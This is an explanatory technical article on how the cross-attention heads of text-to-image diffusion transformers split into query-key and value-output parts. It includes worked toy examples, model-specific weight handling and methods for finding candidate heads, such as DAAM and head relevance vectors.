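# Cross-attention heads in text-to-image diffusion transformers: what their query-key and value-output parts do

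## How text reaches the image, and the two parts of an attention head

A text-to-image diffusion transformer is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, each guided by the prompt. In one much-studied design, the prompt affects the picture only through cross-attention, an operation that many small units called attention heads carry out in parallel. Each head has two parts that can be separated mathematically. One sets how much each region of the picture draws on each word, and the other sets what each word adds to the regions that draw on it. Researchers study these parts separately to find out how a phrase like "a red square above a blue circle" produces the right picture, and why it sometimes produces the wrong one.

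### From noise to a picture

"Diffusion" refers to the training method, which mixes a known amount of random noise into a real image and trains the network to predict that noise. A network that can do this at every noise level can also run the process backwards in steps, from pure noise to an image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the backward run as a refinement from coarse to fine, with structure and detail becoming more coherent as the noise is removed. The number of steps can be chosen, and the experiments below use between 14 and 250.

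The "transformer" part goes back to Peebles and Xie (2022). *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* replaced the convolutional network that diffusion models had used until then with a transformer, the architecture of most language models. A separate, pretrained compressor first shrinks a 256 by 256 pixel image to a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. The transformer cuts this grid into square patches and turns each patch into one long vector, called an image token. Patches two cells wide give 256 image tokens, each standing for a fixed square of 16 by 16 pixels, and halving the patch width quadruples the number of tokens. The network also adds a position code to each token, because nothing else marks where the token belongs in the image.

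The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in the largest model of Peebles and Xie. In a model that uses cross-attention, each layer lets the image tokens exchange information with one another, lets them take information from the text, and then passes each token separately through a small network. Each operation adds its output to the token's vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A component "reads" from the residual stream by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, the network converts each image token into its patch of predicted noise.

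The prompt first passes through a text encoder, a pretrained language model such as T5 or CLIP whose weights stay frozen. The encoder splits the prompt into words or pieces of words, adds an end-of-text marker, and returns one vector for each. These vectors are the text tokens. Each one usually also contains information from other words in the prompt, so the vector for "red" differs from one prompt to another. *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) shows this in a small case study. The researchers encoded "a red apple" and "a green bag and a red apple" and generated an image from the shorter prompt. They then replaced its vectors with those the same words had in the longer prompt, and generated again from the same starting noise. The new image had a solid green region, although the shorter prompt never mentions green. The researchers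 concluded that the vector for "red" from the longer prompt contained information about green. The study used only one pair of prompts, so it doesn't measure how common the effect is. It is an early example of a transplant (many papers say patching), which means copying internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

According to *TIDE* (2026), earlier diffusion transformers mostly used cross-attention, while most of the current leading ones put text and image tokens into one sequence and apply joint attention to it. Cross-attention is the simpler case, and the analysis of heads is clearest there.

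One more ingredient multiplies the influence of the text. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without a condition by discarding the condition at random during training. The recipe for text in *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) replaces the prompt by a null token in 10 percent of the training samples. At generation time the model runs twice per step, once with the null token and once with the prompt. If $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ and $\epsilon(c)$ are the two noise predictions, the step uses

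$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big).$$

A scale of $s = 1$ gives the plain prediction with the prompt. Larger values push the image further towards the text but typically make the results less varied. (Ho and Salimans use $w = s - 1$ instead, so the same guidance number can mean different strengths in different papers.) The scale can also amplify the effect of modifying a head. If the modification shifts only the prediction with the prompt, by $\delta$, the guided prediction shifts by $s\delta$. If it shifts both predictions by $\delta$, the guided prediction shifts by only $\delta$. At $s = 4.5$, the first shift is 4.5 times the second, even though the two experiments may look the same.

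### Binding and attribute retrieval

To draw "a red square above a blue circle", a model has to move the content of "red" from the text tokens into some of the image tokens, in a form that makes that part of the image red, and do the same for "blue". Moving an attribute word's content this way is called attribute retrieval. A model can retrieve both colors and still draw a blue square above a red circle. It also needs binding, which means putting the right attribute on the right object and the object in the right place.

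Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make the difference exact by describing a scene with two lists. The feature code records whether each feature occurs anywhere in the scene, and the object code records which combinations of features occur as objects. The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. Binding information is the information a representation contains about the object code. Huang and colleagues measured it in models that recognise images, but the definition also applies to generated images. If "top" and "bottom" count as features, four pictures share the feature code of the example prompt, because the square can be red or blue and can be above or below, but only one of the four matches the prompt.

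Benchmarks test for failures of this kind. *FineGRAIN* (2025), which evaluates how text-to-image models fail, lists colour binding as a separate failure and tests it with a prompt for a red sheep driving a white car. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still includes attribute binding and spatial relationships among its core checks. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) observe in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* that models have become much better at the attributes of single objects but have improved only slowly at relations between objects.

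Wang and colleagues' experiments come up often in this subject because their prompts closely match the example above. Each describes two coloured shapes and a relation, such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Wang and colleagues trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on these prompts and scored the images separately for colour, shape, binding and relation. Text enters these models only through cross-attention.

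### One head as a formula

Let $z_i$ be the vector of image token $i$ as it arrives at a head, and $c_j$ the vector of text token $j$, both written as rows. What the head adds to image token $i$ is

$$\Delta z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\; c_j W_V W_O, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(z_i W_Q)(c_j W_K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Each head has its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The head multiplies the image token by $W_Q$ to get a query and the text token by $W_K$ to get a key, both with $d_k$ numbers. Their dot product is large when they point the same way, and dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all text tokens, so each image token's weights are positive and add up to one.

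The weight $A_{ij}$ is how much image token $i$ takes from text token $j$. The product $W_V W_O$ is a fixed linear map from a text token to the vector that the head adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this split in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* for attention-only language models with at most two layers, calling the two parts the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same factorisation to cross-attention in an image generator, in the row notation used here. The only real difference is that a head in a language model moves information between words, while a cross-attention head moves it from words to image patches.

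An attention head always runs its two parts together, but Elhage and colleagues justify studying them separately with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with the weights fixed at the recorded values. In the second run, the head's output is a linear function of the tokens it reads, because all of the head's nonlinearity is in the weights. The split is therefore algebraically exact, but this alone doesn't establish what we can conclude from it about a trained model.

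Several things follow from the formula before anyone looks at a trained head.

A given head adds the same vector to every image token that attends to "red", scaled by the attention weight, so its contributions from that word to a square and a circle can differ only in scale. Elhage and colleagues found the corresponding limitation in language models, where a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. In an image model, a head can therefore bind a colour to an object only through its attention weights, unless the text encoder has already encoded the pairing in the token.

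The sum over $j$ also has no order, so shuffling the text tokens leaves the head's output unchanged, and word order is lost unless the vectors $c_j$ encode it. Wang and colleagues trained one model on random word vectors that carried a code for the word's position in the prompt, and another on random word vectors without the code. For prompts of the form "A is above B", the model without position codes retrieved colours and shapes almost as well as the other, scoring 0.90 on colour and 0.86 on shape against 0.93 and 0.88. But it scored only 0.42 against 0.86 on binding, and 0.21 against 0.84 on the relation. These two low scores are about what a model would get if it drew the right shapes 86 percent of the time and chose at random which shape got which colour and which went on top (0.43 and 0.21).

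The attention weights change from step to step as the image takes shape, while, as Bae and colleagues point out, the map $W_V W_O$ stays fixed. The text tokens are fixed too, so for a given prompt each head draws on the same list of vectors at every step. This makes the value-output part much smaller to study. The largest model of Wang and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads and generates an image in 14 steps with two passes each, which gives 4,032 tables of attention weights for a single image and 144 matrices $W_V W_O$ for the whole model.

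Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an early head can affect a later one: through the later head's queries, keys or values. In a cross-attention model, only the first is possible, because the keys and values come from text tokens that the layers never update. An early head writes into an image token, which changes that token's query in the later head and therefore which words it attends to.

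Because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can also ablate a head, which means removing its output to see how the image changes. Bae and colleagues multiply a head's contribution by a number $\alpha$, where zero removes it and anything above one amplifies it. A finer ablation removes a single term of the sum, such as everything that one head reads from the word "above". Ablations and transplants are both forms of causal tracing, the term Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) use in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* for intervening on an intermediate value and observing the output.

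### A head small enough to work by hand

Suppose a head has $d_k = 2$ and there are two image tokens, one from the top of the canvas with query (2, 0) and one from the bottom with query (0, 2). There are three text tokens: "above" with key (1, 0), "square" with key (0, 0), and the end-of-text marker with key (0, 1). Only "above" writes a nonzero vector, (1, 0). That vector can be read as "the square goes here", but nothing in this head gives it that meaning, and a later head would have to make use of it.

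For the top token, the dot products with the three keys are 2, 0 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ gives 1.41, 0 and 0, and raising $e$ to these powers gives 4.11, 1 and 1. The total is 6.11, so "above" gets a weight of 4.11/6.11, or 0.67, and the other two get 0.16 each. For the bottom token, the end marker has the large score, so "above" gets only 0.16. The head therefore writes a strong mark, (0.67, 0), at the top, where the square should go, and a faint one, (0.16, 0), at the bottom.

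If the output vector for "above" changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and its key stays the same, the attention weights don't change, so the head adds a different vector in the same places. If the output vector stays at (1, 0) and the key changes to (0, 1), the top image token gives each of the three text tokens a third of its weight, while the bottom image token splits most of its weight between "above" and the end marker. The bottom token then receives more of the output vector for "above" than the top token does.

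| | Weight on "above", top | Weight on "above", bottom | Written at top | Written at bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 0.67 | 0.16 | (0.67, 0) | (0.16, 0) |
| "above" writes (0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.16 | (0, 0.67) | (0, 0.16) |
| "above" has key (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.45 | (0.33, 0) | (0.45, 0) |

### What the split does not give

The two changes in the table were made inside the head, to its matrices or to a key or value alone. Changing the text can affect both parts of the head at once, because both use the same text token. In the toy example, let the vector of "above" be (1, 0), that of "square" (0, 0) and that of the end marker (0, 1). Let $W_K$ leave each vector unchanged, and let $W_V W_O$ keep the first number and set the second to zero. This reproduces the original head exactly. If the vector of "above" is now replaced by (0, 1), its key changes, and the weights become those in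 the last row of the table. But the value-output part also now gives (0, 0) for the word, so both image tokens receive (0, 0). Someone who saw only the picture would find the mark gone but could not tell whether the patches had stopped attending to the word or the word's output had become zero.

The apple experiment has the same ambiguity. The transplanted vector for "red" went into both the keys and the values of every cross-attention head. The green region may have come from greenish content that the heads wrote, from a change in which patches attended to which words (since apples can be green), or from both. To separate these explanations, we would need to transplant only the keys or only the values.

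The softmax causes a different difficulty. It divides a fixed amount of attention among the words, so the weight on one word depends on the scores of all the others. If we give "square" the key (1, 0) in the original toy head, the score between "above" and the top token is still 1.41, but the weight drops from 0.67 to 0.45. A word's raw score alone therefore doesn't determine how much a patch will read from it. Elhage and colleagues add that scores are not comparable between different queries, and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

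Because words compete for attention weight, the two ways of removing a word have different effects. Setting its term in the sum to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged. Deleting the word before the softmax redistributes its weight among the others. In the toy example, the top token's weights on "square" and the end marker would each rise from 0.16 to 0.5. This wouldn't change the output, because neither contributes to it. In a trained head the remaining words generally do contribute, so deleting one word also strengthens the effect of the others.

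## Writing down the two parts for a particular model

To apply the formula to a trained model, a researcher takes $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ from the model's weight file and works out which vectors they multiply. The second step takes more care because most models change the vectors before they reach the head, and each design does this differently.

### Three ways of connecting text to image

Stable Diffusion, from version 1 to XL, uses a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the image grid in stages and then enlarges it. Several of the stages have cross-attention. Each head's value-output part is a fixed map, as in a cross-attention transformer, but its output is harder to follow because image vectors have different lengths at different stages, so an early head's output doesn't always fit a later head's query matrix. Wang and colleagues left Stable Diffusion XL for future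 work, citing the U-Net architecture and the lack of an explicit position code.

*PixArt-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) inserts cross-attention into every layer of Peebles and Xie's transformer, between the self-attention and the feed-forward network. Image vectors have the same length in every layer, so any head's output can be multiplied directly by the query matrix of any later head. *Sana* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the separate cross-attention but replaces self-attention with a linear variant, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of image tokens instead of its square. The formula for cross-attention still holds because only self-attention changes.

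Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, that using a fixed text representation is not ideal. They instead used joint attention, which lets information flow both ways between text and image tokens, with separate weights for each. Qwen-Image follows this design. FLUX.1 starts with such "double-stream" layers, then switches to "single-stream" layers, in which text and image tokens share weights.

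| Model | Text enters by | Layers | Heads per layer | Text encoder | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | cross-attention | 28 | 16 | Flan-T5-XXL | added to image tokens |
| Largest model of Wang and colleagues | cross-attention | 12 | 12 | T5-XXL, CLIP or random vectors | added to image tokens |
| Sana-1.6B | cross-attention | 20 | 70 (see below) | Gemma-2 | none |
| SANA-1.5 4.8B | cross-attention | 60 | 70 (see below) | Gemma-2 | none |
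| Stable Diffusion 3 | joint attention | $d$ | $d$ | CLIP and T5 | added to image tokens |
| Qwen-Image | joint attention | 60 | 24 | Qwen2.5-VL | rotary |

Stable Diffusion 3 has no single entry because Esser and colleagues trained a family of sizes, with $d$ layers, $d$ heads and vectors of $64d$ numbers. PixArt-α takes its numbers of layers and heads from Peebles and Xie's largest model. The head count of 70 for the SANA models needs checking against the released configuration, because Xie and colleagues give one count per model and don't say whether it is for self-attention or cross-attention. In *SANA 1.5*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) increased the number of layers from 20 to 60 and kept the rest of the architecture the same.

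### Cutting one head out of the weights

A weight file usually combines all of a layer's heads in one large matrix each for query, key, value and output. In the largest model of Wang and colleagues, vectors have 768 numbers and there are 12 heads per layer, so each head has $d_k = 64$ and uses 64 neighbouring columns of the layer's $768 \times 768$ query matrix. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L2H8 is the ninth head of the third layer, and it uses columns 512 to 575. It also uses the same columns of the key and value matrices and rows 512 to 575 of the output matrix. (Some software stores these matrices with rows and columns swapped.) The product $W_V W_O$ for this head is $768 \times 768$, but its rank is at most 64, so the head can write in at most 64 independent directions.

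To test the slicing, a researcher can compute the outputs of all 12 heads from the slices, add them, and compare the sum with the output of the whole operation.

Many implementations also add a constant vector, called a bias, after each matrix. The key bias shifts all of an image token's scores by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it. The value bias makes the head add the same vector to every image token whatever the words are, because the attention weights sum to one. The query bias can't be ignored, because it shifts each word's score by an amount that depends on the word but not on the image token. The head therefore favors some words over others regardless of the image token.

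### What the head receives as a text token

The vector $c_j$ in the formula is rarely the text encoder's own output. PixArt models first pass each encoder vector $e_j$ through a small learned MLP, so that $c_j = \phi(e_j)$. In the T5 models of Wang and colleagues, the MLP maps a vector of 4,096 numbers to the width of the transformer. It runs before the first layer and all layers share its output, so computing $\phi(e_j)$ for the actual prompt gives the exact $c_j$ that every layer uses.

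Splitting a text token into parts, such as "square" plus "this square is below something", and following each part separately is only approximate, because the MLP isn't linear and $\phi(a+b)$ is generally not $\phi(a)+\phi(b)$. Wang and colleagues tested such a split on the second shape word in their prompts, modelling its vector as the sum of four parts: its shape, its colour, the other object's shape and the spatial relation. The sum explained 73.2 percent of the variance in the T5 vectors, but only 53.4 percent after the MLP. The share that only the relation could explain rose from 12.1 to 21.3 percent, so the MLP also changes the relative weight of the parts. They therefore fitted the parts they used on the keys after the MLP, where they can multiply them by $W_K$ directly.

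SANA uses different steps at this point. Xie and colleagues found that the outputs of Gemma-2, a small language model, vary far more than those of T5, and training with them as keys and values often broke down. They normalised the vectors and multiplied them by a small learned number, initialised at a value such as 0.01. They also added a long instruction to the user's prompt before encoding it. A researcher has to repeat all these steps to get the vectors that the heads receive. This includes adding the instruction, because the encoder mixes context into each token.

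### Normalised queries and keys

Esser and colleagues can add a normalisation step to queries and keys to stabilise training, and SANA 1.5 applies one in its cross-attention as well as its self-attention. In Stable Diffusion 3 the step is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and may then multiply each entry by a learned gain. With $q$ and $k$ for the query and key and all gains equal to one, the score becomes

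$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\frac{q}{\operatorname{rms}(q)}\cdot\frac{k}{\operatorname{rms}(k)} = \sqrt{d_k}\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. With $d_k = 64$ the score always lies between $-8$ and $8$, and the lengths of the vectors no longer matter.

Multiplying the raw matrices can then pick out the wrong word. Suppose a query is (1, 0) and two words have keys (3, 4) and (2, 0). The raw products are 3 and 2, so the first word scores higher. But the cosines are 0.6 and 1, so the model gives more weight to the second. Ignoring the query's normalisation can't cause this error, because normalising the query multiplies all of an image token's scores by the same positive number, which makes the weights sharper or flatter but keeps their order.

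Normalising the actual queries and keys keeps the calculation exact. To split a query into parts and measure how much each contributes to a score, one can fix the query's length at its recorded value, much as Elhage and colleagues fix the attention weights. The split is then exact for that run, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a part were removed, because the length would change too. None of this affects the value-output part.

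### Position added to the input, or rotated into the score

In PixArt models, a fixed position vector $p_i$ enters each image token at the start and stays in the residual stream. If $r_i$ is everything else in the token by the time it reaches a head, the unscaled score is a sum of two terms:

$$(p_i + r_i)\,W_Q\,(c_j W_K)^T = p_i W_Q (c_j W_K)^T + r_i W_Q (c_j W_K)^T.$$

The first term needs only the weights, the position vectors and the word vector. Multiplying them gives a map of how much each image position adds to the attention score for the word, before the model has generated anything. Wang and colleagues treat this term as the whole spatial pattern and call that a "first order approximation". The screening method in the next section depends on it. The approximation should be best in early layers, because in later layers $r_i$ contains the output of other heads, much of which also varies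 by position.

With rotary position encoding, the model has no $p_i$ and instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, just before taking the dot product. Rotating both by the same angle leaves the product unchanged, so only the difference in position matters. If a query and a key are both (1, 0), their product is 1 when the two angles are equal, 0.5 when they differ by 60 degrees and 0 when they differ by 90. Real models split each query and key into many pairs of numbers and rotate different pairs at different rates. They don't rotate the value vectors.

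The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of rotary position embedding that places the text tokens along the diagonal of the image grid. The rotation between a word and a patch therefore depends on both the word's position in the prompt and the patch's position in the image. A researcher can still compute a map for one word by taking a recorded query, or an average of several, and rotating it to every position. But the result depends on the chosen query, while the added position vectors in PixArt are known in advance.

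Published descriptions of a model's position encoding can conflict, so it is worth checking which kind the model has. *UniDG* (2026) describes both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as rotary models, whereas Esser and colleagues state that Stable Diffusion 3 adds its position codes to the image patches. SANA has neither kind. Xie and colleagues removed the position encoding and found no loss of quality, which they link to earlier findings that small convolutions with zero padding can supply position implicitly. For such a model, one would have to estimate position vectors from recorded image tokens, for instance by averaging the tokens at each grid position over many images.

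### Timestep scaling and the two passes

Diffusion transformers usually condition on the noise level by scaling and shifting their vectors by amounts computed from the timestep. PixArt-α has six such parameters per layer, three for self-attention and three for the feed-forward network. None acts on the cross-attention between them, so the timestep affects a cross-attention head only through the image tokens.

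Joint-attention models do scale the vectors that enter and leave the attention operation. Write $\bar c_j$ for a text token after normalisation, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ for the scale and shift on the text side, and $\gamma_t$ for the scale on what the image token receives. A head then adds

$$A_{ij}\,\big[(\alpha_t \odot \bar c_j + \beta_t)\,W_V W_O\big] \odot \gamma_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrices don't change, but there is a different overall map at each timestep. In Stable Diffusion 3 the map also depends on the prompt, because Esser and colleagues compute the scales from the timestep together with a single summary vector of the whole text. That vector gives the prompt a route into the image that bypasses the text tokens altogether, so cutting every image token's attention to the text would not remove all of its influence. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*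 (2026) drops the shift and keeps a plain multiplication, which makes the formula simpler.

Guidance also requires keeping track of which pass the attention comes from, because its two passes read different text tokens. Wang and colleagues encode an empty string for the pass without the prompt, so the position that held "above" holds filler instead. They generated 49 images per prompt, recorded the attention of both passes, and analysed the two passes separately. Averaging them would mix weights on a word with weights on filler.

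### Joint attention has four blocks

In a joint-attention head, every token produces a query, a key and a value. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the table of attention weights, with queries as rows and keys as columns, into four blocks.

| Block | Which tokens read | What they read from | Counterpart in a cross-attention model |
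|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text | text | text | none (the encoder has already done this) |
| Text-to-image | text | image | none |
| Image-to-text | image | text | cross-attention |
| Image-to-image | image | image | self-attention |

Block names give the direction of attention, which is opposite to the direction in which information moves, so the image-to-text block carries the prompt into the picture. In a double-stream layer, its value-output part takes $W_V$ from the text weights and $W_O$ from the image weights. The same row and column numbers can mark different blocks in different models because token order varies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, note that FLUX.1 puts text tokens first and Z-Image, another joint-attention model, puts image tokens first.

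The image-to-text block differs from cross-attention in an important way. Each image token has one softmax over all keys, so words compete with image patches as well as with one another. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score between image token $i$ and key $j$, and let $T_i$ be the share of its attention that goes to text:

$$T_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_{ij}} + \sum_{k \in \text{image}} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = T_i\,\tilde A_{ij}.$$

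Here $\tilde A_{ij}$ is the weight that the word would have if the text tokens were the only keys. The factorisation is exact, and it separates which word a patch prefers from how much the patch attends to text. Rescaling the block so that its rows add up to one keeps only $\tilde A_{ij}$, which hides the difference between a patch that barely attends to the prompt and one that depends on it.

The text's share of attention also depends on the size of the image. In FLUX.1, a 1024 by 1024 pixel image has 4,096 image tokens alongside 512 text tokens. If all scores were equal, the text would get 512/4,608, or 11 percent, of each image token's attention. At 2048 by 2048 pixels, with 16,384 image tokens, that share would fall to 3 percent with no change in any score or weight matrix. Trained heads don't have equal scores. For the prompt "An apple", Li, Li and colleagues found that on average about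 a quarter of the image tokens' attention in Qwen-Image went to text.

### Why the fixed list of word outputs disappears

In joint attention, the vectors $c_j W_V W_O$ also no longer form a fixed list, as they do for a cross-attention head, because the layers update the text tokens too. *RefDiT* (2026) writes out a layer of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 as an operation that returns updated image and text tokens, which both go on to the next layer. After the first layer, the token that started as "red" may contain information from other words and from the noisy image, and it differs between layers, denoising steps and starting noises.

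The matrices can still be multiplied together, but they no longer have a fixed input. Multiplying the original vector for "red" by $W_V W_O$ from layer 40 gives what the head would write if the token reached that layer unchanged. Whether it does has to be measured. In Qwen-Image, for example, some text tokens that contain almost no information about the prompt at the start pick up the object's identity from the image.

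An early head can now change a later head's keys and values by writing into a text token, as well as changing its queries. A head that seems to fetch a colour from "red" may be passing on something that another head wrote there.

The first layer is an exception. Its text tokens come straight from the encoder and a learned projection, before any image token has affected them, so the list of word outputs is fixed there apart from the timestep scaling. In deeper layers, researchers usually record the text tokens at each layer and step and multiply those. This gives the exact contribution of each token in that run, but it requires generating an image, and the result may not hold for another prompt or seed.

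## Finding candidate heads from what they attend to

Wang and colleagues' largest model has 144 cross-attention heads, and Stable Diffusion XL has 1,300. Working out what each head writes would take a long time, so researchers first make a shortlist, usually from attention weights. The weights for a word form a map over the image, and a person can see at once whether the map for "square" covers the square.

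The methods below are ordered by how much a researcher has to specify beforehand: a word, then a list of concepts, then a pairing of image regions with words, and finally the shape that a head's attention map should have. They use only the query-key part. A head can attend strongly to a word and write almost nothing for it, so these methods can only suggest which heads to test.

### Averaged word heat maps

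Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, asked which parts of an image each word of the prompt influences. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), saves the attention weights while Stable Diffusion generates an image. For a word $w$, it enlarges the map of every head $h$, layer $\ell$ and step $t$ to the size of the image and adds them all up:

$$D_w(x,y)=\sum_{\ell,h,t}\operatorname{up}\big(A^{(\ell,h,t)}_{\cdot,w}\big)(x,y).$$

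DAAM gets an outline by keeping the pixels where $D_w$ is at least a chosen fraction of its maximum. The method takes little more computation than generating the image once.

Tang and colleagues generated images from 100 real captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0, marked the objects by hand, and measured how much each marked object overlapped with the outline from the summed maps. They calculated overlap as the area in both divided by the area in either. For 80 common types of object, the overlap averaged 64.8 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for marking the whole image and 84.0 percent for a segmentation network trained on those object types. So the summed maps locate objects, although they were not trained to.

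The maps also show imperfect binding, with adjectives spreading beyond the objects they describe. Across 1,000 captions, an average of 78 percent of a noun's outline lay inside its adjective's outline, but only 62 percent of the adjective's outline lay inside the noun's. In a few examples, changing an adjective also changed the image beyond the object it described. Replacing "rusty" with "wooden" in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" changed the shed as well, even with the layout held fixed. In prompts for two objects, such as a giraffe and a zebra, both objects appeared in 72 to 78 percent of images when their outlines overlapped little, but in only 10 to 36 percent when they overlapped heavily.

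However, the sum discards the most important information for finding heads, which is the head each map came from. It also hides how the maps change across steps. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept the DAAM maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separate by step, layer and head, then averaged over layers and heads to follow each word through 30 steps. The maps moved most in the early steps and settled later, which a single averaged map can't show. Keeping the maps separate by head as well takes only more storage, and it gives researchers per-head maps they can sort.

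### Removing a word from the prompt

An averaged map shows where the model attends to a word, but not whether the word affected the image. Tang and colleagues considered testing this by changing the prompt, but decided against it because even small changes produced very different images in their pilot experiments.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) generate an image with Stable Diffusion and record where each word contributes. They then delete one word and generate again with the same random seed. For each head, they compare how its contributions divide among the words before and after the deletion. The divergence between the two distributions is the head's "spike score". Heads with high scores are candidates for handling that word.

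Deleting the word tests whether it matters to the picture, but the score for a single head is harder to interpret because several things change at once. The vectors of the remaining words change, and the softmax redistributes the deleted word's attention among them. The queries also change because the picture does, except in the first cross-attention layer of the first step, where no text has reached the image yet. A late head can therefore get a high score only because its queries come from a different picture.

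An easy control is to delete a word that should make no difference, such as "the", and see how high the scores go. Masking the word inside cross-attention, instead of deleting it from the prompt, also helps because the encoder's output for the remaining words stays the same. Neither method fully solves the problem of changed queries, since any intervention that works will change the image and therefore the queries.

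### Head relevance vectors

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, ranked heads by concept instead of by word. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 34 concepts, such as Color, Material and Animals, and ten words for each, such as "red" and "blue" for Color. They generated 2,100 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads, using 50 steps per image. Of the prompts, 1,000 had the form "A photo of a …" and 1,100 came from a public collection. They applied the following procedure at every step and head.

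1. Take the queries of all image tokens at that head.
2. Pick one word at random from each concept, encode each word by itself, and multiply it by the head's $W_K$. Keep only the keys of the words themselves and drop those of the start and end markers.
3. Compute attention weights between the queries and these keys as if the 34 words were the prompt, and average the weights over the image.
4. Give one vote, for this head, to the concept with the largest average.

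The 34 words are used only for this measurement and don't affect the image. Each head gets 105,000 votes, divided among the concepts. A concept's head relevance vector is its list of 128 vote counts, rescaled to add up to 128 so that the average head has a value of 1.

Attention weights aren't comparable between heads, so it makes sense to count votes instead of adding up the weights. Park and colleagues measured the average size of the scores before the softmax and found that it was 8.1 times as large in one head as in another. If one head gives two concepts scores of 4 and 0, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.98 and 0.02. If another head gives them scores of 0.5 and 0, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. Adding up the weights would let the first head dominate, although both heads rank the same concept highest, whereas with votes each head counts once per step.

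#### Testing the ranking

To check a ranking, Park and colleagues weakened the heads one after another, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and watched for the concept to disappear. They weakened a head by multiplying its attention weights by −2 for every word of the prompt, leaving the special markers alone. This is harsher than an ablation because the head then subtracts twice what it would have added. In an image of a copper object, the copper vanished after they had weakened the 11 most relevant heads for Material, while in the reverse order it stayed visible until they had weakened the 71 least relevant.

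They also compared the ranking with three random orders. For each order, they plotted the CLIP similarity between the image and the concept word against the number of weakened heads, and measured the area between the forward and reverse curves. Over six concepts, the area averaged 10.1 for the head relevance vectors and −0.6, 1.6 and 1.0 for the random orders. The ranking is clearly better than chance on average. But the margin was smallest for Material, the concept of the copper example, where the area was 6.6 for the vectors and 5.9 for one of the random orders. So a single striking image sequence is weak evidence.

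The vectors can also steer the model. Stable Diffusion often misreads ambiguous words, for example by drawing lavender flowers for "A vase in lavender color". Park and colleagues multiplied the attention to "lavender" at each head by twice that head's relevance for Color minus its relevance for Plants. Over ten such prompts, with ten images each, the share of misread images fell from 63.0 to 15.9 percent, as judged by 36 raters. Park and colleagues had picked prompts that the model often gets wrong and chose the two concepts for each prompt by hand. For "A single rusted nut", the correction removed the edible nut but didn't produce a metal one. Because the correction rescales all 128 heads together, the result supports the ranking as a whole but can't confirm the role of any one head.

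The benefit was much smaller for binding. Attend-and-Excite is an existing method that adjusts the image during generation so that the model doesn't ignore any named object. Weighting its heads by relevance raised three automatic scores by 2 to 5 percent on prompts for two animals of different colours.

#### What the votes miss

The procedure averages attention over the whole image, so it can't find heads whose function depends on position in the image. A head that attends to "above" at the top of the canvas and ignores it at the bottom may have the same average as a head that attends to it weakly everywhere. For the same reason, you can't tell from a high value for Color whether the head puts the colour on the right object.

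The vote also depends on the list, because every head has to choose one of the 34 concepts at every step, even if none of them fits. The list seems fairly stable, as adding a 35th concept, Tableware, hardly changed the vectors of the others. But a concept can fail if its words represent it badly. For facial expressions, weakening the heads of Stable Diffusion XL in either order made no meaningful difference, and Park and colleagues suspect that the ten words for this concept were too broad. And because each word goes through the text encoder by itself, the vote can't reflect what the word's vector would contain inside a real prompt.

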